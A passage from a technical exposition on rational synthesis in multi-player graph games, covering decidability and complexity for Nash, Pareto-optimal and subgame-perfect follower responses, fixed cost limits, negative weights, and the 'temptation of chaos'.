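|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower 2 stays out | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exit in round 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Exit in round 2 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Exit in round 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |

Follower 1 never has a reason to change its strategy. Follower 2 can only swap its cost in the countdown for a cost of 10, so an exit is a Nash outcome exactly when it costs follower 2 at most 10.

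If the leader picks 2 and then 3, the exits in the first two rounds cost the leader 4 and 10, which meets the bound. Every later exit costs follower 2 at least 11, and a countdown without an exit costs follower 2 infinity, so follower 2 would rather stay out and the strategy is suitable. If the leader picks 3 twice, the exit in the second round costs follower 2 only 7 and is a Nash outcome. It costs the leader 12, which breaks the bound.

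The same thing happens in any countdown game. In the round where the total jumps past the given number, the leader's cost at the exit is already too high while follower 2's cost is still below its cost for staying out. If the total hits the number exactly, no such round exists. The leader therefore has a suitable strategy if and only if it can win the countdown. Doubling the durations allows the exit to add 1 without creating a tie.

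With more vertices, follower 1 can also influence which durations are available. Suppose that after a duration of 2, follower 1 may move to a vertex where only 2 is possible. A leader that starts with 2 might then reach a total of 4, where the only available duration takes it to 6, so it should start with 3 and then pick 2. In general, the leader has to plan for all of follower 1's moves, as in a game against a hostile opponent.

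The proof depends on the two followers being separate. When the leader picks 3 twice, follower 2 would prefer to exit in the first round, which costs it 1 instead of 7. But follower 1 controls the exit and gains nothing by using it earlier. A single agent controlling both followers would exit in the first round, and the leader's cost would be 6. Under the Pareto definition, this arena is therefore harmless to the leader. A similar argument failed with one follower because there was no indifferent second follower to try every sequence of moves.

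### An open question, and what a designer can do meanwhile

The problem with two or more followers is EXPTIME-hard and may even be undecidable. Bruyère and colleagues leave decidability open in both the original and corrected versions of their paper, and no later work appears to have settled it. They expect that a solution may need new automata techniques. Without costs, the problem with two followers can be solved in polynomial time.

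The open question concerns the search for a strategy, since checking a given machine is only coNP-complete for any number of followers. The problem is therefore decidable if the designer limits the leader's machine to a fixed, reasonably small number of states. An algorithm can guess the machine and then verify it, which places this version in Σ₂ᴾ. Such a limit is often acceptable for a program that has to run on real hardware.

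The designer could also try larger and larger machines. This search eventually finds a suitable finite-memory strategy if one exists. Otherwise it never ends, and the designer can never conclude that the bound cannot be guaranteed.

### Followers with a fixed limit

Bruyère and colleagues look for the source of the difficulty by changing what the followers want. In one variant, each follower i only wants its cost to be below a fixed number dᵢ, so all costs below dᵢ are equally good for it and all others are equally bad. A delivery robot with a deadline might behave like this.

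The exact size of a cost above the limit no longer matters, so finite counters are enough. The algorithm builds the same kind of larger arena as for one follower with small weights, but now with a counter for every player. The leader's counter is capped at c and follower i's counter at dᵢ. With a leader bound of 10 and one follower that wants a cost below 11, this arena has 4 · 12 · 13 = 624 copies of each vertex.

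In the new arena, "arrive within the limit" is a yes-or-no goal, so the tree automaton of Condurache and colleagues applies. The automaton has exponentially many states, and the whole procedure takes exponential time. The argument for PSPACE does not work here, because the count along a branch may now reach an exponentially large number before any state repeats.

This variant is EXPTIME-complete, even with one follower. The proof gives both followers' vertices in the countdown arena to a single follower that accepts any cost up to 10. When the leader picks 3 twice, this follower may take the exit that costs it 7, although an earlier exit would cost it only 1. It therefore behaves like the two followers together. Compared with cost minimisation, a fixed limit makes synthesis harder for one follower, where the cost-minimising problem is NP-complete, but makes it decidable for several.

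Fixed limits also provide a partial test for followers that do minimise their costs. In a Nash response of cost-minimising followers, none can lower its cost alone, so none can bring its cost from above a limit to below it. The response therefore remains a Nash response if we give the followers limits, whatever those limits are. So a leader strategy that works for even one choice of limits also works against cost-minimising followers.

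In the countdown example, the strategy that picks 2 and then 3 passes this test if follower 2 accepts costs up to 10. It fails if follower 2 only wants to arrive eventually, because the exit in the third round is then acceptable too. So the designer may have to try several limits.

The test cannot find every suitable strategy. In the game where A chooses the side and B's costs are 1 and 2 on the left and 3 and 4 on the right, the leader is safe against cost-minimising followers, but the test cannot confirm this with any limit for B. If the limit allows a cost of 2, the bad ending on the left is acceptable to B. If the limit excludes 2, it also excludes both costs on the right, so B has no reason to prefer 3 to 4. With a single cost-minimising follower, a limit just above its lowest cost always works. The open problem therefore concerns followers whose standard for a good result changes with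 what the others do.

### Negative weights

With negative weights, synthesis is undecidable under both definitions of rationality. Bruyère and colleagues start both proofs from a zero-sum game with t running totals, which each move can raise or lower. A runner must reach a target with all the totals at or below 0, and a blocker tries to prevent this. No algorithm can decide in general who wins. The proof of this uses two-counter machines, which are simple programs that can perform any computation. No algorithm can decide whether such a program ever stops.

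For Nash responses, the leader is the blocker. One follower is the runner, whose cost is always 0. Before the game starts, t further followers each get a turn at which they can end the play with cost 0 for every player. The leader's only target is this ending. If none of them ends the play, the i-th of these followers has a cost equal to the i-th total when the token reaches the runner's target, or an infinite cost if it never does.

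As in the reduction from logical formulas, the leader has to ensure that some follower would have done better by ending the game. Suppose t = 2 and the runner arrives with the totals −5 and 1. The second follower could have had a cost of 0 by ending the game, so this is not a Nash outcome. If the runner arrives with −3 and 0, neither follower could have done better by ending the game, and the leader fails. A suitable leader strategy exists exactly when the blocker can win.

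The proof for Pareto-optimal responses gives the environment two goals for each total s, one with cost s and one with cost −s. Unless every total is 0, at least one of these costs is positive. The environment also has an alternative that leads to the leader's target, where it can pick one goal, accept a cost of 1 for it, and lower all its other costs by 1 as many times as it likes. For a single total of 3, the cost vector is (3, −3), and four rounds of the alternative give (1, −4), which dominates it. The alternative never dominates (0, 0), because it always gives one goal a cost of 1.

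The leader therefore succeeds exactly when it can prevent the environment from making all the totals 0, and this is undecidable too. But when the leader succeeds, the environment has no Pareto-optimal response, because another round always improves the alternative. The bound then holds only because there are no responses to check. The Nash proof is more convincing because a Nash response does exist. Two or more followers in front of the game can all plan to end it at once, and the leader then reaches its target.

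Neither proof is of much use for nonnegative weights. With these weights, totals can only rise, so they cannot serve as the counters of such a machine, and the game between runner and blocker becomes PSPACE-complete.

### Several followers with long-run payoffs

For players that collect payoffs forever, Brice obtains some lower bounds by taking an arbitrary game without a leader and adding a leader that owns no vertices. This leader has only one strategy, so synthesis amounts to deciding whether every equilibrium of the original game gives a chosen player a payoff above a threshold. Synthesis is therefore at least as hard as this decision problem.

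In energy games, each player has a store that the weights fill or drain, and wants to keep it from falling below zero. The question about all equilibria is undecidable for these games, so synthesis is undecidable too. For discounted sums, the question is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem, whose decidability Brice describes as a long-standing open question. In both cases, the difficulty is present even when the leader has no choices to make. But with nonnegative reachability costs, checking a fixed strategy is comparatively easy, and the uncertainty is only about finding one.

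Mean-payoff games resemble reachability costs in this respect. Filiot and colleagues solved the threshold problem for one follower, but Brice's thesis lists the problem with several followers as open, for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria. It remains open even if the leader may use only finite memory. In that case an algorithm can check the finite-memory strategies one by one, so it eventually finds a suitable strategy if one exists. Nobody has found an algorithm that also always detects when none exists, and Brice notes that the problem might be undecidable.

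## Missing responses and threats that would not be carried out

A leader strategy is suitable if it meets the bound against every rational response. This condition can be too lenient, because a strategy with no rational response passes automatically, whatever happens when real followers play against it. It can also be too strict when some rational responses depend on threats that no follower would carry out, since it may then reject a strategy that would work in practice.

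### When a rational response exists

With nonnegative integer costs, no leader strategy can succeed merely because the environment has no rational response. For Pareto-optimal responses, this follows from the earlier argument that costs cannot keep falling, which applies to every leader strategy, including those that need infinite memory. The set C(σ₀) is also finite. By Dickson's lemma, any infinite sequence of cost vectors contains an earlier vector that is at most a later one in every entry, so if C(σ₀) were infinite, one of its vectors would dominate another, which is impossible.

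Nash responses need a separate proof, because each follower chooses its strategy alone. Fix any leader strategy σ₀. For a history h, let gᵢ(h) be the lowest total cost that follower i can guarantee once the token has followed h, if all the other followers work against it and the leader keeps to σ₀. Gale and Stewart proved that if one side wins a game by reaching some goal after finitely many moves, then one of the two sides can force a win. The other followers can therefore keep follower i's total cost from being lower than gᵢ(h). This holds even when gᵢ(h) is infinite, because on a finite arena a follower that can force a visit to its target can do so within some fixed cost.

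Now let the followers play as follows:

1. Each follower starts with a strategy that achieves its guarantee from the initial vertex.
2. Whenever another follower's move lowers the cost that a follower can guarantee, that follower switches to a strategy that achieves the new guarantee. This happens only finitely often, because the guarantee is a natural number or infinity.
3. If a follower leaves the resulting play π, the others switch to their best joint strategy against it.

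Follower i's total cost on π is at most gᵢ(h) for every history h along π. If follower i leaves π after h, its total cost is at least gᵢ(h), since its own moves cannot lower the cost it can guarantee. It therefore gains nothing by leaving, so the strategies form a Nash response.

Le Roux (2013), in *Infinite Sequential Nash Equilibrium*, proves a much more general theorem. An infinite game in which players take turns has a Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions. First, no player has an endless sequence of better and better outcomes. Second, one side can always force a win in the two-player games obtained by dividing a player's outcomes into good and bad. Costs satisfy the first condition because no sequence of natural numbers decreases forever. Other payoffs may violate it, so *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (2014) also studies approximate equilibria.

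With long-run average payoffs, the follower may have no best response, as in the waiting game of Filiot and colleagues. Read literally, the definition of synthesis then allows the leader to meet any threshold by announcing a strategy that leaves the follower without a best response. Brice suggests that a leader with infinite memory can do the same with discounted sums, but this appears to be a mistake. With discounting, the payoff from leaving very late is almost equal to the payoff from never leaving, so if waiting longer is always better, never leaving is a best response.

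### Preferences that leave no equilibrium

Missing responses can matter a great deal, as the undecidability result mentioned earlier for automaton-defined preferences shows. In *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, Bruyère and colleagues do not require these preferences to be orderings. A player may therefore prefer each play to itself, in which case no equilibrium can exist. The leader must ensure an outcome that it prefers to a reference play, rather than one that meets a cost bound.

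Cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-complete in this setting. For each follower, an automaton of polynomial size reads a candidate play, guesses how the other players would punish a deviation, and checks that no deviation leads to a play the follower prefers. Verification is also PSPACE-complete, and the proof applies the same method to the product of the arena and the leader's machine.

Bruyère and colleagues use the infinite Post correspondence problem to prove that non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable even with one follower. An instance of the problem is a finite set of tiles, each with one word on top and one at the bottom. The problem asks whether some infinite sequence of these tiles, with repetitions allowed, spells the same text along the top and the bottom. No algorithm can answer this for every set of tiles. For example, one tile could have 0 on top and 01 at the bottom, and a second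 tile could have 10 on top and 01 at the bottom. Using the first tile once and then the second forever is a solution, since both texts are 010101… .

In each round, the leader picks a tile, and the follower either goes on to the next round or stops the game on the left or on the right. If it stops on the left, the play spells the top word of the current tile, and the leader then writes an infinite text. If it stops on the right, the same happens with the bottom word. A leader with a solution can always continue with the words of the tiles it would have picked next.

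| Follower stops in round | Text on the left | Text on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 10 10 10 … | 01 01 01 01 … |
| 2 | 10 10 10 10 … | 01 01 01 01 … |
| 3 | 10 10 10 10 … | 01 01 01 01 … |

The follower has the following preferences:

- It prefers stopping on the left in round 1 to never stopping.
- It prefers stopping on the right in round 1 to stopping on the left in round 1, provided that the two texts are equal.
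- On the left, it prefers stopping in round k to stopping in round k + 1, provided that the text for round k is the top word of tile k followed by the text for round k + 1.
- On the right, it prefers stopping in round k + 1 to stopping in round k, provided that the text for round k is the bottom word of tile k followed by the text for round k + 1.

An automaton can check these conditions because the texts it compares are shifted by only a few letters. If the leader's tiles and texts come from a solution, all the conditions hold, and the follower always prefers another play to the one it chose. On the left it would rather have stopped earlier, in round 1 it would rather have stopped on the right, and on the right it would rather have stopped later, so no equilibrium exists. If the leader's choices don't come from a solution, some condition fails, and the corresponding play is an equilibrium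 because the follower prefers no other play to it.

The leader's preference relation in this proof is empty, so no outcome can satisfy its requirement. A leader strategy is therefore suitable exactly when it leaves the follower without an equilibrium. An engineer who wanted the system to achieve something would probably not accept such a strategy.

Requiring one particular tile to appear infinitely often makes the problem even harder. No search can then confirm every "yes" instance, whereas for many undecidable problems a search can do this and runs forever only on some "no" instances.

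The problem remains undecidable even if a response is required to exist. Bruyère and colleagues add an exit at the start of the game, where the leader chooses between a good and a bad ending. The follower cannot compare the exit with any other play, so taking the exit is always an equilibrium. To succeed, the leader must now choose the good ending and, as before, leave no equilibrium in the rest of the game, which is where the difficulty lies. Success is no longer vacuous, because the exit guarantees that a response exists.

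These results do not settle whether synthesis is decidable for reachability costs with several followers, even though such costs are a special case of these preferences. The proof uses an infinite sequence of ever better plays, which cannot exist when costs are natural numbers. It also uses a follower that compares the words two plays spell, whereas a cost-minimising follower compares only their total costs. Synthesis is decidable with one cost-minimising follower, and an undecidability proof for several would have to work in games where every leader strategy has a Nash response.

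Bruyère and colleagues suggest restricting preferences to smaller classes for which synthesis becomes decidable again. Their main candidate is the class of recognisable relations, where a preference depends only on which of finitely many categories each play belongs to. A follower with a fixed cost limit has such a preference, since all that matters is whether the cost is below the limit. A follower that minimises its cost does not, because its preference distinguishes between infinitely many costs.

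### The temptation of chaos

In *Rational Verification for Nash and Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) object to vacuous success even when the leader has nothing to decide. Their example uses subgame-perfect responses, in which the followers' strategies must remain a Nash response after every history consistent with the leader's strategy. Two followers pass a token back and forth, starting with follower 1, and either can stop when it has the token. Payoffs are long-run averages, and higher is better.

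| How the play ends | Follower 1 | Follower 2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower 1 stops | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follower 2 stops | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 3 | 0 |

No subgame-perfect response exists. Suppose follower 1 plans to stop at infinitely many of its turns if the token keeps coming back. Follower 2 then prefers to stop before the next such turn, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. But then follower 1 gets 2 by passing, so it should never stop. Suppose instead that follower 1 never stops from some turn on. Follower 2 then never stops either, because it gets 3 if play goes on forever. That leaves follower 1 with 0, so it would rather stop and get 1.

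The leader gets 0 however the game ends. Yet under the usual definition, its only strategy guarantees a payoff above any threshold, even a million, because the environment has no rational response to check. Brice and colleagues call it the temptation of chaos when a leader does well under this definition by making rational behaviour impossible.

Their remedy is to test the strategy against responses that are as close to rational as possible. A response is ε-subgame-perfect if, after every history, no follower can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The test takes the smallest ε for which such a response exists and requires the leader to meet its threshold against all ε-subgame-perfect responses. In the example, the smallest ε is 1. If both followers always stop when they have the token, follower 1 could gain 1 by passing it, and follower 2 could not gain anything. The leader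 therefore passes the test only for thresholds below 0, as it should.

If a machine leaves some of the leader's moves open, Brice's thesis uses a separate ε for each strategy the machine allows. Otherwise, a strategy with no exact response could go undetected because another strategy has a response.

For a leader strategy with finite memory, the new test changes nothing in energy games, in discounted-sum games or for Nash responses in mean-payoff games, because exact responses always exist in these cases. But for subgame-perfect responses in mean-payoff games, it raises the complexity of verification from coNP-complete to Pᴺᴾ-complete. Pᴺᴾ is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call a solver for NP problems.

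The algorithm finds the smallest ε by binary search. Brice and colleagues prove that this ε always exists and has only polynomially many digits, so polynomially many calls to the solver are enough. One more call determines whether some response at this ε violates the threshold.

The hardness proof encodes a logic problem in the value of ε. The problem is to find the first satisfying assignment of a given formula, in dictionary order, and decide whether it makes the last variable true. Brice and colleagues build a game in which the binary digits of the smallest ε give this assignment. If the assignment is false, true, true, for instance, the smallest ε is 0.011 in binary, or 3/8.

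The remedy restores a meaningful answer but provides no safety margin. When exact responses exist, it uses ε = 0 and so does not cover followers that are only nearly rational. A designer who worries about such followers still has to choose a larger ε, as Balachander and colleagues recommend.

### Threats that followers would carry out

In the threat game, subgame perfection removes the response that ends at L, because B would lose by carrying out its threat at u. B must therefore plan to move to a, so A prefers u to L. The play to a is the only subgame-perfect outcome, so the leader can guarantee a cost of 1, whereas it could not guarantee any finite cost against Nash responses.

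Only the followers' plans have to pass this test. The leader may announce moves that would hurt it, such as the threat to go to z in the one-follower example, because it cannot take them back.

Every subgame-perfect response is also a Nash response, since the histories it must cover include the start of the game. A leader strategy that meets the bound against all Nash responses therefore meets it against all subgame-perfect ones. The threat game shows that the converse fails. In cooperative synthesis, the implication goes the other way, so a strategy that works with subgame-perfect responses also works with Nash responses. The converse can fail here too, because a threat can help the leader. If L were the leader's only target, a favourable Nash response would exist, but it would depend on a move that B has no reason to make.

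With one follower, the two definitions give the same outcomes. Suppose a play has the lowest cost the leader's strategy allows. The follower can plan to follow this play and, after any history that leaves it, to switch to a lowest-cost play still available. This plan is optimal after every history, so the play is also a subgame-perfect outcome. The NP-completeness result for one follower therefore holds for both definitions.

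With several followers, subgame perfection excludes only threats that would make the follower worse off if carried out. It does not restrict a follower who is indifferent between moves. In the example with v₀ to v₅, if the leader announces the move from v₁ to v₂, follower 2 can still send the token to v₅ after it has arrived. In the trust game, stopping remains the only outcome, because taking is in B's own interest.

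A designer also needs to know whether the followers would reconsider their plans after an unexpected move. People usually would, but a simple program might carry out a harmful instruction that was left in because nobody expected the token to reach the vertex where it applies. For followers that don't reconsider, the guarantee against all Nash responses is safer, although it may be impossible to obtain.

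### Finding a strategy against subgame-perfect responses

The mean-payoff example shows that subgame-perfect responses can be missing, so we need to check whether they exist for reachability too. Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2024) note in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* that when players care only about whether they reach their targets, every leader strategy has a subgame-perfect response. The same is true with costs if all the followers' weights are positive. To find a response, we can cut the game off after n moves, solve it backwards from the end, and repeat this for ever larger n. At each history, some choice recurs for infinitely many n, and we can select these choices so that they are consistent with each other. If a deviation lowered a follower's cost, it would do so after finitely many moves, so it would already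 lower that cost in one of the shorter games.

Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues solve the synthesis problem for yes-or-no goals with a game between Prover and Challenger, like the one for Pareto-optimal responses but with two Provers:

1. Prover 1 chooses the leader's moves.
2. Challenger proposes the followers' moves and predicts which players will achieve their goals.
3. Prover 2 accepts each proposed move or makes a different one on behalf of the follower concerned.
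4. After such a deviation, Challenger makes a new prediction, which has to show that the follower gained nothing by deviating.

The Provers win if the leader achieves its goal or if Challenger's proposals turn out not to be a subgame-perfect response. For example, they can expose an empty threat in a yes-or-no version of the threat game, where a is everyone's only target. Challenger proposes that A move to L and predicts that nobody will achieve their goal. Prover 2 moves A to u instead. Challenger now has to predict that A still fails, so it proposes that B move to b. Prover 2 instead moves B to a, where B reaches its target, so the proposed move to b was not rational for B.

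Prover 1 sees only the path of the token, not Challenger's proposals and predictions. If it saw those too, it could adapt the leader's moves to the response Challenger had in mind, but the leader has to commit to its strategy before the followers respond. This restriction makes the game difficult to solve, since three-player games with hidden information are undecidable in general. In this game, however, Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues merge the two Provers into one player and then remove the hidden information, which leaves an ordinary two-player zero-sum game.

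For parity goals, which can express all the usual requirements on infinite plays, the resulting algorithm takes time exponential in the number of vertices and doubly exponential in the number of players. This puts the problem in 2EXPTIME, and it is also PSPACE-hard. An earlier method, which translated the problem into a logic for reasoning about strategies, took triply exponential time. For a fixed number of players, the new algorithm takes exponential time for parity goals and polynomial time for yes-or-no reachability.

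The method does not extend directly to costs. Challenger would have to predict the followers' costs, not just which followers succeed, and nobody has found a bound on how large those predicted costs might need to be. The tree automata for Nash responses face the same obstacle.

The EXPTIME-hardness proof for two cost-minimising followers also applies when responses must be subgame-perfect. In the countdown arena, follower 2 decides only whether to enter, and follower 1 has a cost of 0 whatever it does. Neither can make a threat that it would regret carrying out, so every Nash response is subgame-perfect. Excluding empty threats therefore does not make the search for a leader strategy easier in the worst case.

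Verification seems to be harder for subgame-perfect responses than for Nash responses. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* cites an earlier result that, in games where every edge has weight 1, deciding whether a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists within given cost limits is PSPACE-complete. Applying this result to the product of the arena and the leader's machine gives a polynomial-space check of the machine against all subgame-perfect responses. The corresponding check for Nash responses is coNP-complete, so it makes sense to run it first. If the machine passes, it is safe under both definitions. If it fails, the certificate describes the bad play but not the threats behind it, so the designer still has to find out whether the followers would carry out those threats.
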